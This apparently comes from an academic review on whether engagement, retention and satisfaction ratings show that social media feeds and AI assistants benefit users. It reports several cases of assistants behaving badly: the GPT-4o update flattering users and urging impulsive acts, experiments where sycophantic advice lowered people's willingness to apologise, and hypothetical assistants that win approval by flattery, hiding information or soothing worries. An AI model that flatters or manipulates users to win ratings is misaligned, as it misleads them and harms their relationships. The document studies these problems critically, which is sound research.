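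People vary widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the work, reports that self-control problems add less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than a hundred minutes for 13%. A company that knew only a heavy user's total minutes could not tell which of these groups the user belonged to.

People can use social media more than they would like and still get a lot out of it, so overuse alone doesn't show that it harms its users on the whole. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American users, and cite estimates that single platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. But those larger figures are also inferred from people's choices, so they could count people like Ben as gaining. In the experiment, paying people to cut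 down raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the gain was in concentration and avoiding distraction, and the changes in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant.

The other 69% of use is not necessarily good for people. The estimate compares actual use with what people would choose without temptation, and habit still influences that choice. Allcott and colleagues point out that habit need not make anyone worse off, since it can reflect learning. But if a habit has changed what someone plans to do with their evening, the estimate counts the planned hours as wanted, whether or not the change was good.

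### Comparing what people engage with and what they ask for

Another way to check engagement is to ask users about individual posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

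On average, readers rated the algorithm's choices higher than recent tweets, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets the algorithm chose were much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier too. Across all topics, the algorithm's choices also made readers slightly happier, so it was not simply picking unpleasant posts.

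Milli and colleagues found only a small overall preference for the ranked feed, but the difference in use is large. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a long-running experiment in which Twitter users with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with the ranked feed. The two results measure different things, since people might rate each tweet about the same and still enjoy reading more of them. But if the extra reading measured how much better users liked the ranked feed, we would expect a clearer preference.

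Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same twenty or so tweets by what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. Nobody used this feed, so the study could not show whether it would have improved users' lives. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, described in the section on randomised tests of feeds, tried alternative rankings on people's real feeds.

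Some kinds of engagement may be much better evidence of user welfare than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. People tended to follow accounts whose posts matched their own values (average rank correlation 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against those values (−0.15).

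The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well. The posts they replied to hardly did, with an average correlation of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, perhaps because people often reply to argue. According to Epstein and colleagues, X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If so, part of the trouble is that the ranking treats an argument as a stronger sign of approval than a like. The evidence about replies is thin, since the study covered only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and few were replies. Acting against their stated values also doesn't necessarily leave people worse off, since some enjoy an argument.

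### The defence from retention

A defender of behavioural data could still argue that companies should look at whether people come back. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, although the impulsive self can prolong the visit. Retention should therefore be harder to inflate by appealing to impulse than clicks or minutes are.

There is good evidence from inside the companies that a ranking change can move engagement one way at first and the other way later. Cunningham and colleagues drew on public and leaked documents and on a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. They report that Facebook, in an experiment, removed several quality filters, including filters against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years they were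 less active than everyone else. When YouTube reduced the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group.

A platform that tested these changes for two weeks, as many do before a launch, would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both. The longer test also comes closer to long-run demand, which von Weizsäcker would use to measure welfare.

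Retention and time spent can also move in opposite directions. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports a test, on a large Chinese video service, of a change meant to spare users unwanted recommendations. The change raised retention, but time spent on content fell, so a company that relied on time alone would have rejected it.

*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) examines a difficulty with long experiments, which is that some kinds of user leave faster than others. A new algorithm might greatly improve the service for users who get little from it and make it slightly worse for those who get the most. The algorithm could perform better in a short test but do harm in the long run, as the most satisfied users gradually leave. The average quality of recommendations among the remaining users can also rise simply because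 badly served users have left.

#### Inferring value from the timing of visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, develop the defence into a method. They are researchers at Meta, and they propose to estimate what a user values from when the user returns. Each visit makes further visits more likely, but they assume that the effect of an impulsive visit fades quickly while the effect of a useful one lasts. The rate at which a user arrives at time t is

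λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′))]

The sum runs over past visits at times t′, and μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of them. Each visit prompts, on average, α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, faster than the usefulness effect, which fades at rate β₂.

Suppose one visit prompts 0.3 extra visits through impulse, with the effect decaying at β₁ = 1 per day, and another prompts 0.3 through usefulness, decaying at β₂ = 0.1 per day. A day later, the impulsive visit adds about four times as much to the arrival rate as the useful one, but after a week the useful visit adds more than fifty times as much as the impulsive one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough visits, each kind of content's contribution to each effect can be estimated from this timing. In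 their simulations, recommending by estimated usefulness gave users much more value than recommending by engagement. They have not shown that real people's visits follow this pattern.

#### Looking for what people value most

Engagement may also fail to track benefit because the platform has not shown people enough different things. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a platform that offers two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone, while niche items appeal enormously to a small fraction of users and slightly repel the rest. If that fraction is small enough, a platform that maximizes picks will never show a niche item, so it never learns which users would have loved one.

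Besbes and colleagues have the platform first offer one popular item and one niche item, then drop the niche item if the user's choices suggest that they don't care for it. For a platform that gives future engagement nearly as much weight as present engagement, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53%. Utility changes much more than engagement because engagement counts each pick once, however much the user enjoys the item. If one user in a hundred values niche items at 99, finding that person raises average utility by about 1 but adds only a few picks.

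This result is useful to companies because it suggests that they can serve people better without measuring utility. But the whole gain goes to the small group who love niche items, so the 53% depends on adding up utility across users, most of whom are indifferent. The model also treats each user's tastes as fixed, which leaves out the possibility that the platform creates a love of niche items rather than discovering it.

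#### Why habit affects retention too

Retention solves the problem of the impulsive self only if users return by considered choice and because they benefit. Asha and Ben return to their assistant equally often, although only she has gained from it. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour. Their method separates fast effects from slow ones and attributes the slow ones to usefulness. But the *Digital Addiction* experiment found that past use still had an effect more than a month later, and habit is the most natural explanation. The method could count such a habit as a lasting benefit.

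Running the experiment for longer does not remove this difficulty. Over two years, users may tire of clickbait, but they may also form habits and let other pastimes go. Cunningham and colleagues report that people assigned to chronological feeds use the platforms less and return less often, and that the difference lasts for months or years. The ranked feed may serve people better, be more habit-forming, or both. Retention is still better evidence than clicks, since it at least rules out products that people try, dislike and abandon.

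### Finishing a task and returning for company

The same engagement count can mean opposite things because people use chat assistants for such different purposes. Someone who needs help with a tax form wants to finish quickly. If the assistant takes ten messages to do what it could have done in two, engagement is higher but the user gets less value, as with the long series of instructional videos. A short conversation is a good sign here, provided that the form is correct. So is a return the next year with another form, because the tax office created that need, not the assistant.

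Even for work, activity can grow much faster than results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Some of the extra activity may have gone into improving each release, and releases may take time to catch up. But a company that measured its assistant's benefit by coding activity would probably have overstated it several times over. In programming, at least, one can count results separately from use of the assistant.

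Companionship and emotional support have no such separate product. Two studies from 2026 examine how the amount of use relates to users' well-being.

Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot, for four weeks. Their average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a scale from 0 to 10. They also reported better sleep and relationships, and left home slightly more often. People who used Ash on more days, in more sessions or for more total minutes improved more. Using it on ten more days was associated with about 0.27 more points of life satisfaction. The number of messages people sent had no statistically significant relation to any of these outcomes.

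The associations were weak, with each measure of use explaining about 1% of the differences in outcome that remained after accounting for people's starting scores. The contrast between messages and minutes is also not sharp. For life satisfaction, the estimate for messages was positive too and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, so the study does not show that messages are irrelevant. The number of messages did predict how strongly people felt that they and Ash were working towards the same goals, a feeling that a company could easily mistake for evidence that its users were getting better.

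The study had no control group, and people often seek help when they are at their worst and would have improved anyway. It included only people who answered a survey in the app after four weeks, which leaves out most of those who stopped using it. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes Ash, and the other two report payment or funding from it. Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that encouraging people to return regularly may help them more than encouraging long conversations. That would follow if regular use caused the improvement, but people who are improving may find it easier to keep up a routine.

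The association runs the other way in a longer study of a different kind of product. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and to be doing so intensively. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being, even after adjusting for well-being at the first. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, which appeared to account for most of the association between use and lower well-being.

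A retention metric would count these users as successes, but the study cannot show that the companions made them worse off. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not tell whether heavy use came before or after the loss of contact. Someone whose relationship ended during the year might have seen fewer people, felt worse and turned to a chatbot as a result. The effects were also small. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated, through less time with others, with a drop of about 0.02 standard deviations in well-being. Nearly two thirds of the original participants dropped out, although Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure.

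The two studies do not contradict each other, since a support tool might help over four weeks and a companion might displace friends over a year. Neither can show how its users would have fared without the product. Randomised comparisons, such as the ChatGPT deactivation trial described later, are better suited to that question.

### When engagement is still evidence of benefit

Engagement is evidence of benefit when people who gain from a product are more likely to engage with it than people who lose from it. This is most plausible when people have a goal that came from outside the product and can tell whether the product helped them reach it, as with a route planner. In such cases, whether people return with new tasks is a better measure than time spent on each task, because a long time may only mean that the product is slow.

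For entertainment, where spending time is part of the point, engagement tracks welfare best when little of the use is impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no item is very likely to hook the user, and all items have about the same value, a platform that maximises engagement cannot do much worse for users than one that maximises welfare. For example, suppose the time each item takes would be worth 1 to the user elsewhere, no item has more than a 10% chance of hooking the user, and every item's value is within 0.1 of 3. Suppose also that the best possible feed gives sessions of two items, worth 4 in total after subtracting the value of the user's time. The feed with the most engagement must then be worth at least about 3.26 a session on the same measure.

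A platform can roughly check whether it meets these conditions by suggesting breaks and measuring how many people leave immediately, since someone still enjoying the session would tend to carry on. It can also ask people how long they meant to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest looking at the number of users alongside session length, because longer sessions among fewer people are a warning that the content has become more moreish and less valuable. The comparison therefore has to include people who have left, and it has to run long enough for the novelty to wear off.

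None of these checks can detect whether using a product has made life without it worse. That requires measuring other parts of people's lives, such as their sleep or time with friends, but only for a sample of users. If a well-measured sample showed that frequent users of a music service were generally better off for having it, the company could reasonably treat frequent use as a good sign among similar users. The makers of a companion app could not rely on that result and would have to study how frequent use relates to welfare among their own users.

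## What satisfaction ratings measure once users have adapted

A company that wants to know whether its users are better off could ask them. People can report things that their behaviour doesn't show, such as regretting three hours spent on an app. Asha and Ben, who used the same assistant equally often, might answer differently if asked how their lives are going. But users answer with the information, expectations and tastes they have at the time, and months of use can change each of these.

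### Three things a rating can miss

Some effects of an assistant's response appear after the user has rated it. Suppose Priya quarrels with her sister, and an assistant helps her write a cutting message. She thinks the message is excellent and gives it a thumbs-up. Over the next month her sister stops calling, and Priya wishes she had waited a day before sending the message. Her rating accurately recorded what she thought at the time, but the company would have to ask her again to learn how things turned out.

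A rating can also hide a change in what the user compares the service with. Ben wants company, as he always did, but a year with the assistant has made his friends seem inattentive. On the invented scores used earlier, where both he and Asha started at 10, their answers would depend heavily on the wording of the question:

| Question, once both are used to the assistant | Asha | Ben |
|---|---|---|
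| How much better is an evening with the assistant than one without it? | +4 | +4 |
| How does this evening compare with your usual evenings? | 0 | 0 |
| How does this evening compare with evenings before you started? | +4 | −2 |
| How good is this evening, on a fixed scale? | 14 | 8 |

The top question asks for the same comparison that Asha and Ben make when they decide whether to open the assistant, so the company learns nothing from the answers that it didn't already know from their use. A comparison with usual evenings misses any gain or loss that has become routine. The last two questions distinguish Asha from Ben only if Ben remembers his old evenings accurately and still uses the scale as he used to. If he once called an evening worth 10 "good" and now calls an evening worth 8 "good", his answers will show no change. The same shift can hide a benefit. Someone whose assistant halves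 the time they spend on paperwork may be delighted with it in March and call it adequate by June, though it still saves them as many hours.

The hardest case is a taste that the system created. By spring, Maya gives her evenings of comedy videos the highest rating. She remembers the choir accurately, has not lowered her expectations, and regrets nothing, but she no longer cares about singing. Unlike Ben, who gets less of what he has always wanted, she gets plenty of something she has only recently come to want. For a desire theorist, whether her rating leaves anything out depends on whether what she wanted in autumn still counts toward her welfare.

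### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but sometimes people keep pursuing something they enjoy less and less, as can happen with drugs or gambling.

A rating given right after a session mostly measures liking, whereas usage mostly measures wanting, because someone with a strong urge to open an app will open it whether or not they enjoy it. Survey questions can also measure wanting, since users can say they would miss an assistant or intend to use it again without enjoying it.

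As Ben gets used to the assistant, he enjoys it less but wants it more. If he rated each session candidly on a fixed scale, his ratings would fall while his use held steady or rose. A company could detect this divergence only by collecting both ratings and usage data. But even an accurate measure of enjoyment covers only the time people spend with the product, and a hedonist would also want to know how they feel during the rest of the day.

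### A month with a friendlier assistant

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials, with 3,534 British adults in total, that tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people talk repeatedly to an assistant that behaves like a friend.

The researchers started from Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, and trained a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Adding the vector made the model more relationship-seeking. Its replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences of its own, and expressions of interest in getting to know the user. Subtracting the vector made the replies formal and impersonal. The researchers used five strengths, from −1 (the most formal) through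 0 (the unmodified model) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking), and each participant talked to only one version. They estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaves like the version with a strength of about 0.28.

In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers also randomized whether each person discussed personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

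These are the main results after repeated use. Each figure compares people who had one of the two relationship-seeking versions with people who had one of the two formal ones:

| Outcome | Difference for relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was, average over the month | No significant difference (+0.2 points) |
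| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | No significant difference (+0.04 standard deviations) |

The relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagingness shrank because their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the formal versions rose by 0.19. Over nineteen further sessions, these changes add up to about seven points, with slightly more than half coming from the rise in the formal versions' ratings. A developer who relied on the first session would therefore overstate the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold. The friendlier version still led after a month, so a developer who waited that long would still choose it. The most popular strength of friendliness was 0.5, and the strongest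 setting put some people off.

People became more attached to the friendlier versions while those versions were losing their appeal. Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress by asking participants each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. It rose by about 1.9 points a week on average across all versions, and faster for the more relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the model.

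Kirk and colleagues also looked for wanting in behaviour. At the end of the study, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model. The odds of doing so were about twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once, though the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials. The relationship-seeking and formal versions did not differ significantly overall on this measure, partly because many users of the most formal version also said goodbye. The evidence that friendliness increases wanting therefore comes mainly from what people said.

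The researchers then sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. About 23% had come to want the AI more and like it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a sign that dependency may be forming. This is not the share who became dependent, because everyone was put in a group, even people whose answers had barely moved. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one, and one more for every 11 when they also talked about personal matters instead of policy.

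This attachment did not come with better psychosocial health, measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being. An effect on emotional health of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction is unlikely, but this estimate compares friendly versions with formal ones, so it doesn't show whether talking to an AI is better for people than not talking to one. People who discussed personal matters finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had a single conversation, the personal group did about as well and the policy group did slightly better, though this comparison was between the two trials and so was not randomised. Personal conversations may therefore have kept people from a benefit they could have had from other conversations,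 without making them worse off than before.

The trial also bears on whether an assistant can create a taste for itself. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their earlier answers. In the other trial, a single conversation had no significant effect on this intention a month later. But the people with repeated exposure answered on the last day of the study, so the trial didn't measure how long their new intention lasted. Their intention may also have changed because they learned what an AI companion is like, which would be a change in beliefs rather than tastes.

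It is equally hard to tell why the friendlier versions lost their appeal. Someone whose rating falls from 70 in the first week to 67 in the fourth may enjoy the model less, or may enjoy it just as much but expect more. The researchers could have learned more by asking everybody, at the end, to rate the same conversations with an unfamiliar assistant. If people who had spent the month with a friendly version rated these conversations lower than people who had spent it with a formal one, the month must have changed how they judged.

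Because Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour to attend sessions on a fixed schedule, they also could not observe how often people would have come back by choice, the most direct sign of wanting outside a laboratory. People who seek out an AI companion might become more attached than these participants did, and participants who found the sessions tedious would normally have stopped.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

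The steering vector that made the model friendlier also made it more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The model's score on standard sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, though the trials used a slightly narrower range. Users may therefore like a friendly assistant partly because it flatters them, which they can enjoy without recognising it as flattery.

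OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several changes was to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an additional reward signal in training. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and their patterns of use. These users seemed to like it. The company's other tests of the model's behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch was designed to detect sycophancy.

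Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the updated model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. The model flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

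OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made this worse. This is an early assessment of several combined changes, so the episode can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. It does show that three kinds of user data, including usage, can favour a version that the company later decides is bad for its users. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

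The full release lasted only a few days, which is little time for people's tastes to change. The ratings more likely failed because people judged individual answers before they could see what habitual flattery would do. Some users were displeased, and user feedback helped alert OpenAI after the release. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues for assistants that serve users' long-term well-being, notes that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and complained again when it became cold. Some people may have grown to expect warmth, but the two sets of complaints may also have come from different people.

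### Advice that people rate highly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested flattering advice in two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people imagined being someone whom online commenters had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read an AI's reply that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In the other, 800 people talked for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their past. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

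In both experiments, people who received flattering advice were more convinced that they were in the right, by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined dispute and 1.0 in the real one. They were also less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, by about 1.5 and 0.5 points. Yet they rated the quality of the replies 9% higher, reported more trust in the model, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. They seem not to have noticed the flattery, because they described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as others described the critical one that way.

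The comparison in the second experiment exaggerates the case somewhat, because its critical model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most good advisers would be. Part of the difference in ratings may reflect dislike of harsh criticism. Part of the difference in willingness to apologise may come from people who gave in to that criticism, some of whom may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured what people said they would do and did not check whether anyone apologised.

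The finding matters for users' own welfare mainly if flattery makes them lose relationships they value. It also suggests that this harm would be hard to detect by asking users later. Priya will regret her message only if she comes to see it as a mistake, and an assistant that took her side would make this less likely, so she might lose her relationship with her sister and still give the advice the top rating a year later.

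### How users rated conversations that might have harmed them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm of this kind in real conversations with Claude, made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. They used Claude models to classify about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves.

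Most of their measures concern the potential for harm. For example, a conversation counts if the assistant confirms a user's belief in a plot against them, judges whether the user's partner is a bad person, or writes messages for the user to send to that partner word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which risked distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

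Sharma and colleagues also examined a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This doesn't by itself show that people approve of being harmed. Someone who asks for the exact wording of a difficult message may get just what they need, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer to an assistant.

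In the smaller set of conversations where harm seemed to have occurred, users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs because of the assistant gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Users gave a thumbs-up much less often when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message the assistant wrote and then regretting it. Users could mark the assistant down only for harm they had recognised, which excluded any false beliefs they still held.

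Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers detected harm. They often judged that an action went against someone's values because the person said they regretted it, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. This method would miss harm that people regretted only later or never mentioned to the assistant. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The first problem affects the figures for false beliefs less, because most of the users who had acted on such beliefs still held them.

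Williams and colleagues fed these ratings straight into training in their simulations, but developers don't have to. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, then used the reward model to select among them. This didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common, so the reward model neither reproduced the users' apparent preference for them nor corrected the problem.

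### What people say they want from a feed

These results are a reason not to rely on quick ratings, but there are other ways of asking users. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users did not want more of the political posts the algorithm chose for them. The company could not have learned this from clicks. A more ambitious approach is to ask people what their whole feed should be like.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the two kinds of preference in Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react to them as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts and divided ten coins among them according to how much of each kind they would want in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but did not react to such posts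 significantly more often.

In interviews, twenty of these young adults then built a news feed from fifteen posts and compared it with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement. Most were more satisfied with their own feeds, which put more reliable sources near the top and had about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement-ranked feed. Kim and colleagues conclude that ranking by stated preferences could be a "promising complement" to ranking by engagement.

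The evidence supports little more than "complement". The researchers excluded people whose reactions and coins agreed, so the study can't show how common the conflict is. Participants built the feed for one of three fictional people, and they may have chosen worthier reading for someone else than they would want themselves at the end of a long day. The rival feed was not personalised, unlike the feeds platforms use. Four of the twenty participants built something close to an engagement-driven feed, two of them because they did not know which news sources were reliable. Nobody used a feed long enough to get used to it.

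People also find it hard to say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. An AI then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover, and which qualities would make a post welcome or unwelcome. Others revised their descriptions alone, with similar guidance. The researchers built feeds from real posts to match each description. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built after the interview, 29% preferred the one built from their first description, and 23% had no preference. Those who revised alone were split almost evenly.

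An unaided answer is therefore a rough guide to what someone wants, and a good interviewer can improve it. But Popowski and colleagues designed their interviewer to suggest directions and raise considerations that people had overlooked, so it may have shaped some preferences as well as uncovered them. A platform that used such an interviewer would again influence the tastes it was measuring, although users could at least see and reject its suggestions.

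Asking for stated preferences mainly helps with impulsive use. If a platform interviewed Maya in spring, she would describe a feed full of comedy.

### Which questions survive which problem

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one optional version of their assistant trained and judged by outcomes after the conversation, such as whether users regret what they did or have made progress towards their goals. They argue for this without presenting new data. They say companies seldom do it because later outcomes are expensive to collect and hard to trace to a particular reply, whereas approval is immediate and plentiful.

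Delayed questions would fix only some of the problems. This table compares them with other designs, assuming that people answer honestly:

| Survey design | Effects that come later | A standard that has moved | A taste the system created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up straight after an answer | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Question about regret some weeks later | Caught, if the user recognises the harm | Missed | Missed |
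| Repeated questions about countable things, such as evenings spent with friends | Caught, for whatever the survey counts | Mostly caught | Visible only if the survey covers what the user has given up |
| Goals recorded before use, with progress checked later | Caught, for those goals | Mostly caught, if progress is countable | Caught, but welcome changes also count as failures |
| Description of an ideal feed, given after long use | Missed, unless the user has noticed them | Missed | Missed |

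OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would help with harms that users come to recognise. But if users' standards are also shifting, waiting longer gives those standards more time to shift. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of how engaging the model was drifted over the month, and it is unclear why. By contrast, a question such as how many friends they had seen that week would have meant the same thing at the end as at the start.

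A drawback of countable questions is that somebody has to decide what to count. A survey that recorded evenings with friends would show Ben losing his friends, but it would show a loss for Maya only if it also covered singing.

Recording people's goals in advance lets them make that choice themselves. If Maya had told the platform in autumn that she wanted to pass her choir audition, a survey in spring would show that she hadn't tried. But the survey would record the same failure if the videos had led her to take up stand-up comedy and she now performed every week and loved it. Comparing her autumn and spring answers can show that her tastes have changed, but a company would still have to decide whether to judge the year by what she wanted in autumn or what she wants in spring.

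## Which preferences should judge a change in preferences

Suppose researchers could watch the same person live through a year with a system and a year without it. They would know everything the system had changed, but they would still need a standard for deciding which year was better. The person's own answer might depend on which year they had just lived through.

### Three people and six standards

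Leo listened only to pop. He found opera tiresome, though he wished he could hear in it what his grandmother did. His music recommender started playing him an occasional aria after the film scores he liked. A year later, he was going to the opera every month, and his old playlists bored him.

Nadia moved to a new city and wanted to make friends. She began talking to a companion chatbot in the evenings, and a year later she preferred talking to it to meeting people. She was content and no longer wished for friends. Without the chatbot, she would have joined a running club and made friends there.

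Jonas is a programmer who took pride in solving problems himself. He now codes only with an assistant and gets far more done, but he finds coding alone tedious and can no longer debug a long program unaided. He doesn't intend to go back, although he wishes he still enjoyed working things out.

Was the year with the system better for each of them than a year without it? That depends on the standard:

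| Standard | Leo | Nadia | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes held before use | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Tastes held after use | Better | Better | Better |
| Only changes that both approve | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Tastes the person would have had without the system | Worse | Worse | Depends on what "without" means |
| The person's preferences about their own preferences | Better | Worse when she started, better now | Worse |
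| Health, skill and friendship, whatever the person wants | Little difference | Worse | Depends on which skills count |

### Tastes before and after

All three are worse off by the tastes they started with. Few people would accept this about Leo, who has found something he loves. If we always judged by earlier tastes, we would have to say that nobody benefits from an education that changes what they care about.

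A system trained to serve people's earlier tastes would also tend to preserve them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot fitted to the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them even if he would otherwise have come to question them. They also use Bob and his conspiracy theories to show how a recommender can profit from changing tastes. If Bob were already a believer when the system learned his tastes, it would similarly keep showing him conspiracy theories and would draw him back if he lost interest. Asking him again later what he wants might not help, because he would probably ask for more of them.

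Serving a user's earlier preferences can even require changing them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that went by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

All three gained, judged by the tastes they ended up with. The argument for asking people afterwards is that they know more about what they are judging. Leo, for example, has lived with both pop and opera. But Nadia knows only what the chatbot is like, not the friendships she would have made, so her approval is weaker evidence than his. People who come to favour whatever they have will also approve of most changes, good or bad.

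Later tastes are an especially risky target for training. When each day was scored by Bob's tastes on that day, showing him conspiracy theories scored higher than doing nothing only from the third day. If every day is scored by his final tastes, it scores higher on the first day, by 100 points to 10. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would end up content with fast food, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

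Carroll and colleagues consider the usual way of training chat assistants similar to judging a change by the preferences people have after it, since people compare answers after reading them. An assistant can then score well by persuading its raters, for instance by flattering them or hiding information.

### Changes that both sets of tastes approve

A more cautious standard counts a change as a gain only if the person approves of it by both their earlier and their later tastes. Someone who wants to learn Spanish, practises with an assistant and is glad of it a year later easily meets this standard. But the person has to judge the whole year rather than each evening, because Ben preferred to spend the next evening with his assistant both before and after he got used to it, even though his welfare fell.

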